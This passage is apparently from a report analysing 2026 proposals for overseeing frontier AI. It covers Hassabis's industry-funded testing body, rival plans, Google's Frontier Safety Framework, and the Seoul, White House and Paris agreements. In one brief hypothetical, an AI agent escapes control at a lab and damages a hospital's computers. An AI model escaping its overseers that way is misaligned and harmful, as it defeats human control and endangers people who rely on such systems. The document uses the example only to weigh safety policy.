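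A ban could also hurt defenders. According to a Fortune story that Kahn lists, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model while fighting off an autonomous cyberattack because the safeguards on American models had hindered its defense.

Because the threshold moves, it can exempt models as capable as ones the body previously thought worth testing. Suppose the best models gain 5 points a month and the body always keeps the threshold 10 points below the best score. A developer three months behind is 15 points below the best, so all its models are exempt. If the developer publishes the weights, an exempt model may well be more dangerous than the equally capable model that the body thought worth testing three months earlier.

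A fixed threshold would avoid this, but it would cover more small developers as computing gets cheaper, including the start-ups and universities that Hassabis wanted to exempt. It might be better to fix the thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as building a complete cyberattack, and let those for general abilities rise. Hassabis wrote only that the body should update its benchmarks to keep pace with AI.

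### Amodei's and Altman's alternatives

Two of his rivals had recently published their own plans. Amodei's essay came out about a month earlier and took the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as its model, as SiliconANGLE reported. Altman argued in the Financial Times for something like the IAEA. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the three plans.

| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
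| Model | FAA | FINRA | IAEA |
| Who runs it | A federal agency | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | An international forum led by the United States |
| Its power | It can block a release from the first day | It reviews volunteers' models, and might later control access to the US market | It certifies companies and countries, which need approval to get frontier models and markets |

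All three men wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and wanted the United States to set the terms. They disagreed mostly about who should have final authority.

The FAA must approve a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers, and it can ground planes already in service. If Heron failed under Amodei's plan, officials could stop its release immediately. Under Hassabis's plan, they might have to persuade the lab not to release it, at least until the mandatory stage. Amodei's plan is stronger against a lab that would rather take the risk. It is also harder to set up, because a new agency with legal powers needs legislation, and the Trump administration had publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. Kahn therefore thought Hassabis's plan was politically astute, since it was voluntary at first, kept the government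 at some distance and cost taxpayers little.

A government agency isn't necessarily independent of industry either. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Regulators often depend on companies for expertise. This is especially likely in AI, where experts at the Council on Foreign Relations say the people able to test frontier systems increasingly work for private firms.

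The choice between the two plans depends partly on timing. If dangerous models are a year away and a new law would take three, a weak body that can start now is worth having. But that body could make the law less likely if politicians decide that the labs have already dealt with the problem. Bengio's roadmap would reduce this risk by setting in advance when the voluntary stage ends.

Hassabis's version won support from leaders of rival AI companies. Altman and Musk both called it "thoughtful", and Musk thought it a good starting point for discussion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent", although Anthropic's chief executive had proposed something stricter. Peers, in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, also lists as supporters Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and the investors Ashton Kutcher and Chamath Palihapitiya.

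Musk and Sacks had both helped stop the White House order in May. Sacks said in July that Hassabis's idea had merit and was better than the government trying to regulate frontier AI directly. So at least part of the plan's appeal to him was that it might prevent stronger regulation.

### A watchdog that the labs pay for

A body that depends on the labs' money may hesitate to fail their models. Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, called the proposal a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry determined to race ahead. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner said self-regulation was bound to create conflicts of interest.

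FINRA's record supports them. Kahn recounts that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of putting the brokerages that fund it ahead of the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. If breaking a rule saves a company $50 million and the company has a one in five chance of getting caught, any fine below $250 million leaves it better off on average.

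The eventual penalty in Hassabis's proposal, exclusion from the American market, would be far more severe than most fines. But the body might be reluctant to impose it on one of the companies paying its staff. When FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none in the first year. The consultancy SLCG, which advises securities litigation firms, found at least 13 it thought deserved the label. The power to coordinate a slowdown could also go unused.

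Hassabis's main protection against this is an independent majority on the board. It would probably help, but experts at the Council on Foreign Relations write that FINRA's public governors already have to outnumber its industry governors, and people still worry about new conflicts of interest gradually drawing the public governors away from the public's side. The experts compare industry funding of AI tests to the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies rated investments for the companies selling them.

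Their solution is to use money from outside the industry to write the standards, including the definition of "safe", and the labs' money to buy shared testing equipment. Heron's developer could then delay the purchase of new computers by threatening to stop paying, but it couldn't lower the passing score. The government could also collect a compulsory levy, so that no lab could threaten to withhold its contribution. Both solutions would make the body less voluntary, and an administration that liked the plan because it was cheap might not want to provide the outside money.

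Labs could influence the results by controlling access to their models, as well as through money. The Council's experts note that labs currently decide, one release at a time, whether outside testers get access to a model, and require those testers to sign non-disclosure agreements. Labs could still do this during the voluntary stage of Hassabis's proposal. Even fully financially independent testers can't report on a model they haven't seen, and they may judge a lab's model leniently to get access to its next one.

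### Whether the rules protect the biggest labs

Axios reported that critics also feared that rules meant to make AI safer could end up protecting the largest companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a complicated certification process requires. If complying cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of its revenue on it, while one with $100 million would spend 20%.

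Hassabis replies that smaller companies would be exempt unless their models reached the frontier. This protects most start-ups, but a start-up would face the costs just as it became a serious competitor to the big labs. The body could reduce this burden by basing its fees on revenue and doing the testing itself, so that a newcomer with an excellent model would only have to submit it for testing.

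Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a harsher accusation in September, saying the leading American labs were forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, The Straits Times reported. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, and said the dispute was about who writes them and whose interests they protect. Gomez competes with these labs, so he has an interest too, but his question about who writes the rules is fair. Under Hassabis's plan, Frontier Labs would help design the first tests, while companies below the threshold would have no comparable role apart from the seats for open-source representatives.

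Safety rules can help large companies and still be worth having. Aviation rules make it very hard to start an airliner manufacturer, but few passengers would give them up for that reason. The objection is strongest against requirements that are expensive to meet and catch few problems. An outside body with its own held-out tests would be well placed to find and drop those requirements, as long as it isn't controlled by the companies they protect.

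### From an American body to an international minimum

Hassabis gave the international step one short paragraph. He wrote that the American effort would be "a strong starting point" for shared standards, and that "ideally" it would spur other countries to reach a consensus on the most serious risks. He had proposed a national body that other countries might one day follow, although Axios described it in a headline as a "U.S.-led global AI watchdog".

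The only incentive Hassabis offered foreign companies was access to American customers. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* said it was unclear why they would otherwise submit to American approval. Kahn thought market access could be quite effective, because many countries' medicines regulators already rely heavily on US Food and Drug Administration decisions. If the AI body's tests were good enough, other governments might accept its results to save themselves the work.

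This would bring in companies that need American customers, but a government building a model for its own army doesn't need them. Kahn warns that such a model could stay outside the system and still threaten people everywhere. A Chinese lab that earned most of its money at home, or mainly wanted to spread its open-weight models in developing countries, would also lose little by refusing.

China has promoted a competing body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Days after Hassabis published his essay, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should develop AI together, without one country dominating it, and offered Chinese technology and training to developing nations. Xi is unlikely to let American officials decide which Chinese models are safe. Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations expect even allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to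 let an American body funded by American companies set international standards.

In January, Hassabis had told Chang that one nation acting alone was no use unless the whole world agreed on some minimum standards. Six months later, he proposed that one nation start. He can defend the change for testing, because a review of up to 30 days would shorten American labs' lead by no more than a month. But by his own race-to-the-bottom argument, an American body couldn't sustain a slowdown for long without China.

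Hassabis didn't say who would negotiate with other countries, whether those countries could change the American tests, or who would inspect a lab in Beijing. Countries could fill this gap by each having their own testing body, agreeing on common tests and accepting each other's results. A Chinese institute would then test Willow, an American one would test Heron, and neither lab would have to give its model to a foreign government.

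American and British institutes already work together, and tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities the month Hassabis published. But mutual acceptance requires each side to trust that the other is testing honestly. It is also much easier between allies than between rivals, because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon contains information about how to make it.

Other leaders called for an international system that autumn without settling these questions. On 22 September, 21 countries and the EU asked for international oversight of frontier AI, and the next day Altman told the UN Security Council there should be national and international standards. Stan (2026) reported both in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

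### What the labs planned instead

For a few days in July, the American part of the plan seemed likely to go ahead. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would answer to the SEC, and that Wiles was reviewing it. The SEC already has the legal power to delegate work to a self-regulatory body and supervise it.

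CAISI, the government's own testing office, was in difficulty at the time. Its head, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and Kahn reported that the office was believed to have lost influence in power struggles within the administration. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. A new body could have offered testers more stability, but the same administration officials would have had to agree on who should oversee it.

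The plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, had publicly opposed it, according to 李's article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

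The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that the three companies had begun their discussions before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis. By 24 September, the companies had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

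They planned to do this without government oversight, the part of the FINRA model that they most needed to keep. FINRA's members can't ignore it because a federal agency backs it. The labs' authority could write the same tests that Hassabis described, but it couldn't keep Heron, let alone Willow, off the American market unless the government stepped in. Stan noted that the plan set out no enforcement powers. The three labs could agree by contract to obey the authority, but a lab can usually leave such a contract.

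The authority would support outside testing before release, accredit auditors, write rules for reporting safety incidents and decide how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also run tests. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do all the testing that frontier models needed, but nobody had settled how CAISI and the authority would share the work.

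The group had considered several people for the leadership, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI, were possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Respected leaders would make the authority more credible, but they would have only the power over a lab that the lab's contract gave them.

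Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, but could come under the standards later if their models reached the threshold. This partly supports Gomez's complaint, since three companies would have designed the system before most of their competitors joined. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, doubted that another organisation would solve the problem. This person said that companies and policymakers sometimes create institutions in response to public concern.

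The authority appears not to have opened by early December 2026, less than four weeks before Hassabis's end-of-year target. The government had meanwhile moved on to other arrangements. It obtained voluntary commitments from the companies in the White House Accord, and its new AI task force began work in October and told labs to report incidents, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

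In Congress, the main proposals were closer to Amodei's idea than to Hassabis's. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government testers inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release, so Heron could not help build its successor before being tested. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a lab's models improve. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress had passed the draft that week, they would have started in the middle of 2028, when AGI might already be arriving, according to Hassabis's latest forecast.

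## Google's own safety commitments and the agreements it signed

Google has had written rules about dangerous AI abilities since 17 May 2024, when Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework. The lab revised them in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, according to its *Frontier safety* page. Google has also signed agreements with governments and other companies. These rules and agreements are the best evidence of how much of Hassabis's shared minimum his own company accepts.

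### Thresholds and what they trigger

Google built the framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm unless its developer added safeguards. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to the entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

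In biosecurity, for example, a model would reach a critical capability level (CCL) if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Machine learning research had two CCLs. The lower one was speeding up algorithmic progress at a leading lab about threefold, and the higher one was automating all AI research for a fraction of the cost of human researchers. The higher level would be recursive self-improvement, which the single-winner view depends on, so Google had already defined a warning sign for it in 2024.

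Google planned to test its models every time their effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips. If a lab doubled its computing in a year and its algorithms became three times as efficient, its effective compute would grow sixfold, so the compute rule alone would require one round of tests that year. The three-month rule covers improvements made after a model's main training.

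The tests are meant to give a warning before a model reaches the CCL. When a model sets off a warning, Google draws up a response plan. Security measures make it harder to steal the model's parameters, and deployment measures make it harder for customers to misuse the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025, set off the warning for helping with cyberattacks. Google concluded that the model had not reached the CCL, but decided to test for cyber abilities more often and to speed up work on safeguards.

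Before releasing a model that has reached a critical capability level (CCL), Google reviews whether it has reduced the associated risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework extended these reviews to large-scale use inside Google of models that had reached the advanced CCLs for AI research (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Hassabis's own later proposals left out internal use and covered only a model's release to customers.

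The framework is much weaker on independent checks, because Google chooses the thresholds, designs the tests and decides whether a model has passed them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, was the only update the company published without a press release. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes its stricter security standard but calls its new section on governance thin. It concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability. Hassabis's plan calls for outside testing, which Google can't supply on its own.

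### When Google's measures depend on its rivals

In version 1.0, Google wrote that if a model set off a warning before the safeguards were ready, Google would pause further deployment or development, or add other protocols to keep the model from reaching a CCL unprotected. The second option allowed Google to continue without a pause, but the passage didn't make a pause depend on what anyone else did.

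In version 2.0 of the framework, published in February 2025, Google wrote that some safeguards lose much of their value to society if other developers don't use them, and that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google DeepMind (2025), which announced that version, called security a collective-action problem and asked all frontier developers to work towards common standards.

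The argument is sound for theft. If ten labs each had a model that could carry out serious cyberattacks, and each model had an independent 20% chance of being stolen, the chance that at least one would be stolen is 89%. If Google made its own model impossible to steal, the chance would still be 87%. With only two labs, the same effort would cut the chance from 36% to 20%. Perfect security at one lab therefore achieves less as the number of comparable labs grows, and almost nothing if one of them publishes its weights.

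The argument is weaker for accidents than for theft. Once criminals have one stolen model, a second one adds little to what they can do. But if an agent escaped control at Google and damaged a hospital's computers, carelessness at other labs would not reduce the harm. Google's condition covered the framework's protocols in general, not only the security measures that the argument best supports.

A lab can apply this condition more gradually than a promise to pause if everyone else does, because it can keep some safeguards and drop others. But Google would judge for itself whether rivals had done enough, a weakness critics also find in other conditional promises. The sentence didn't specify how many rivals had to adopt similar protocols, or whether Chinese labs counted.

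### The Seoul commitments

Four days after publishing version 1.0, Google joined 15 other companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, with thresholds for risks it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

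That promise made no exception for a company whose rivals carried on. It is hard to reconcile with the condition that Google added nine months later in version 2.0, which it published in time for the Seoul deadline. The two are compatible only if Google never drops a safeguard that it needs to stay below its thresholds.

The Seoul commitments had a wider membership than most of the agreements that followed. The signers included Zhipu.ai, a frontier developer in Beijing now called Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 later worried Western security researchers. Zhipu.ai accepted the same written promises as Google two years before Hassabis asked for international minimum standards. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that more companies had joined by February 2025.

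But each company set its own thresholds, so two signers could keep the same promise while accepting very different risks. The agreement had no inspector and no penalty for breaking it. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), four developers had earlier agreed at Bletchley to let outsiders test their models before release, but Politico found in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access.

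### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Within a week anyone with a free Gemini account could use it. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Experts told TechCrunch that the card had too little detail and did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. One of them, Peter Wildeford, thought it was impossible to verify from the card whether Google was keeping its public commitments.

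Google first responded that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on the Gemini models, told TechCrunch that the company wanted feedback before the full launch, had already tested the model for safety, and would publish a model card when the model became generally available.

In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay and said Google had not been clear about which outsiders had tested the model. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. But it also said it had given the institute the model only after the release.

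Google has a reasonable defence against the claim that it broke the Seoul commitments. Companies that signed agreed to be open about how they carry out the commitments and to explain how outsiders take part, if at all, but the text sets no deadline for publishing test results and doesn't require testing by governments. Google's defence is weaker for its July 2023 promise to the Biden White House to publish reports on all significant new models it released to the public, because a model that anyone can use for free is public even if its maker calls it experimental.

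The delay caused no known harm. The critics mainly complained that nobody outside Google could check its claims while millions of people were starting to use the model. Hassabis's July 2026 plan for testing before release would address this if it covered experimental releases.

### The pledge on weapons

On 4 February 2025, the same day it published version 2.0 of its framework, Google rewrote its AI Principles. The original principles dated from 2018, when thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. In those principles, Google said it would not pursue weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, technology likely to cause overall harm, or anything that contravenes international law and human rights. The new version dropped this list and promised human oversight and "appropriate" care to stay in line with widely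 accepted principles of law and human rights.

Hassabis and Manyika explained the change in a joint blog post. They wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

This was a large change for Hassabis. TIME has reported that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders had obtained a promise that the military would not use their technology. Hassabis later told Perrigo that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted any more, which follows the same reasoning as the blog post. By April 2026 Google had signed the contract that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks.

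Reading this as a race to the bottom is partly right, since OpenAI had removed its own ban on military use a year earlier. But Hassabis and Manyika argued that helping democratic governments with security was good in itself, which would be a reason to drop the pledge even if every rival kept theirs. They didn't claim that competition had forced them to drop a pledge they would rather have kept.

Their argument makes it harder to agree on shared standards with China, because a Chinese negotiator would be asked to trust safety rules promoted by people who also want China's rivals to lead. Agreement is still possible, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while both were building weapons.

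### Testing by the American government

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI, the US government's testing office, early access to their models. This moved Google closer to Hassabis's proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar agreements, which they had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities (Claims Journal, *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models*, 2026).

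The agreements cover testing before and after release. Developers may give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *frontier AI national security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Testing these versions can show what a criminal could do after getting around the safeguards, while a tester who sees only refusals learns just how good the safeguards are.

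When Hassabis proposed voluntary testing in July, his company had already agreed to some. His plan would have added published thresholds, an independent board and a route to mandatory testing. On 4 August, the day before he gave up his post, Google and other large AI companies met officials at the White House to settle how the government would review frontier models. The result was another voluntary framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the government was not publishing the rules and that smaller labs were unhappy about it. Without access to the rules, start-ups can't prepare for the tests and foreign governments can't copy them.

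Google's firmest obligations come from laws rather than agreements with other labs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Google can still rewrite its framework, but the state can now fine it for ignoring the current version. In 2025 Google also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though it complained that European rules could slow innovation. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, a law that applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, including a Chinese one. Of the rules Google already has to follow, the Act is probably the closest to an international minimum, although its reach comes from the size of Europe's market rather than from agreement between rivals.

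### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a "Super Intelligence" safety accord with President Trump. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord is not limited to systems that surpass people. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

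Nobody can take a company to court for breaking the accord, which was described as "morally binding", according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This contrasts with the slower pace that Hassabis had said he would prefer and had supported again earlier that month.

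On 3 December, the companies and the chairs of the White House's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Each company is to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports a January date for board reviews.

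The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before standards to audit against are agreed. This order is defensible, since an auditor needs time to learn how a lab works and could help write sensible standards. But a company could also hire an undemanding auditor in December and then, in January, support standards it already meets.

An audit of internal controls also checks a company's procedures rather than its model. Auditors might confirm that Google ran every test its framework requires, that the right executives saw the results and that nobody could skip a step, but the model could still be dangerous if the tests were poor. An inspector from Hassabis's proposed body would run the tests or write new ones. A good system needs both, because even a lab with perfect tests can ignore the results.

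It is also unclear how independent the auditors will be. Each lab will choose its own auditor and presumably pay it. Critics saw a similar conflict of interest in Hassabis's plan, but this one is worse because an auditor with only one AI client may lose all its work in the field if that lab fails the audit. The body Hassabis proposed would have drawn money from many labs, so it could have survived losing one.

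The accord has some value even without penalties. The administration froze Anthropic's best models overnight in June without any settled procedure, so a company would be unwise to miss a deadline it had agreed with the president. But that pressure depends on the White House's priorities, and it could disappear after an election or a change of mood without anyone repealing a law.

### Google's absence from the Paris Call

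On 9 November, six weeks after Google signed the accord, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced an international declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

The list of signers was still changing that week. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. Google is on neither list, although the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind is based, is on the second. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the White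 House Accord.

Google does not appear to have given a public reason for not signing the declaration. The American government's refusal to sign can't be the whole explanation, because three large American companies signed anyway. Google may have objected to a particular commitment. Or, since the declaration remained open to new signers, it may not have finished its internal approvals in time.

Much of the text would have required little change from Google. Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets them decide when testing is warranted. Google already does both to some extent.

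The declaration goes further by requiring companies to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, so it also applies before release. The signers also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent testing. This could be the most expensive commitment in the document for a company that operates in most countries, because the declaration doesn't specify what happens when two authorities disagree.

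The declaration says little about enforcement. Stanciuc reports that it set no shared limits on risk, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought it lacked means of enforcement. The Dutch and French versions call for urgent results in "risk management and verification", while the Canadian version mentions only risk management. Signers would publish their non-sensitive test results in a common format, so that outsiders could compare labs. They agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation on serious incidents "would help".

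Google's refusal to sign therefore did little to reduce public protection in the short run, but it is still evidence about the company's priorities. Hassabis had called an international understanding on minimum standards "vitally needed", and his company could have supported one by signing, with almost no downside. But he no longer ran the lab by then, and it is not publicly known who in the company made the decision.

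### Measured against what Hassabis asked for

Hassabis wanted outsiders to test models before release and rules to cover every frontier developer. The voluntary arrangements of 2024 to 2026 fall short of these goals in different ways.

| Arrangement | Who is covered | Who checks | Penalty in the text | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Safety Framework | Google | Google, with outside help when it chooses | None | None |
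| Seoul commitments | 16 companies at first | Each company | None | Yes, including Zhipu.ai |
| CAISI agreements | Five American developers | The US government | None | None |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Internal teams and hired auditors | None | None |
| Paris Call, without Google | Ten companies at first | Independent testers, "where appropriate" | None | None |

No arrangement matches both his idea of outside testing and his idea of who should take part. The CAISI agreements come closest on testing, but CAISI has them only with American developers. The Seoul commitments come closest on participation and include a Chinese company, but that company promised to do its own testing.

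Google has mostly accepted measures that delay it very little. Audits, safety teams and a few weeks of testing don't threaten its competitive position, so it can adopt them without waiting for China. This is consistent with Hassabis's position, since he asked for worldwide agreement mainly on a slower pace. But a record of accepting such measures is almost no evidence of whether Google would accept a rule that significantly slowed it down.

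At the G7 leaders' lunch in Evian in June 2026, Hassabis and Amodei proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Canada supported the idea but that nothing binding came of it. Such an alliance could agree on tests more quickly than the whole world could, but it would leave out China.

### How close an international minimum is

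Governments were talking about AI far more in late 2026 than when Hassabis spoke at Davos. The UN Security Council discussed it in September. France did not join that month's call by more than twenty countries for oversight of frontier AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, but organised its own declaration in November. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international standards to the G20 in 2027.

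These efforts overlap, and some governments have joined one but not another. In December 2026, a lab that wanted to meet an international minimum standard would not have known which test to run, what score to reach or whom to report the result to. The G20 can give the subject more weight because both the United States and China are members, but it cannot bind them. If Hassabis is right that AGI may come in 2028 or 2029, an agreement in principle at the end of 2027 would leave a year or two to write the tests and decide who inspects whom.

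Talks between the United States and China matter most, since their labs build nearly all frontier models. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. An incident channel could help stop an accident from becoming a military crisis. It doesn't require either country's labs to test anything, and neither government has publicly offered to let the other check a model.
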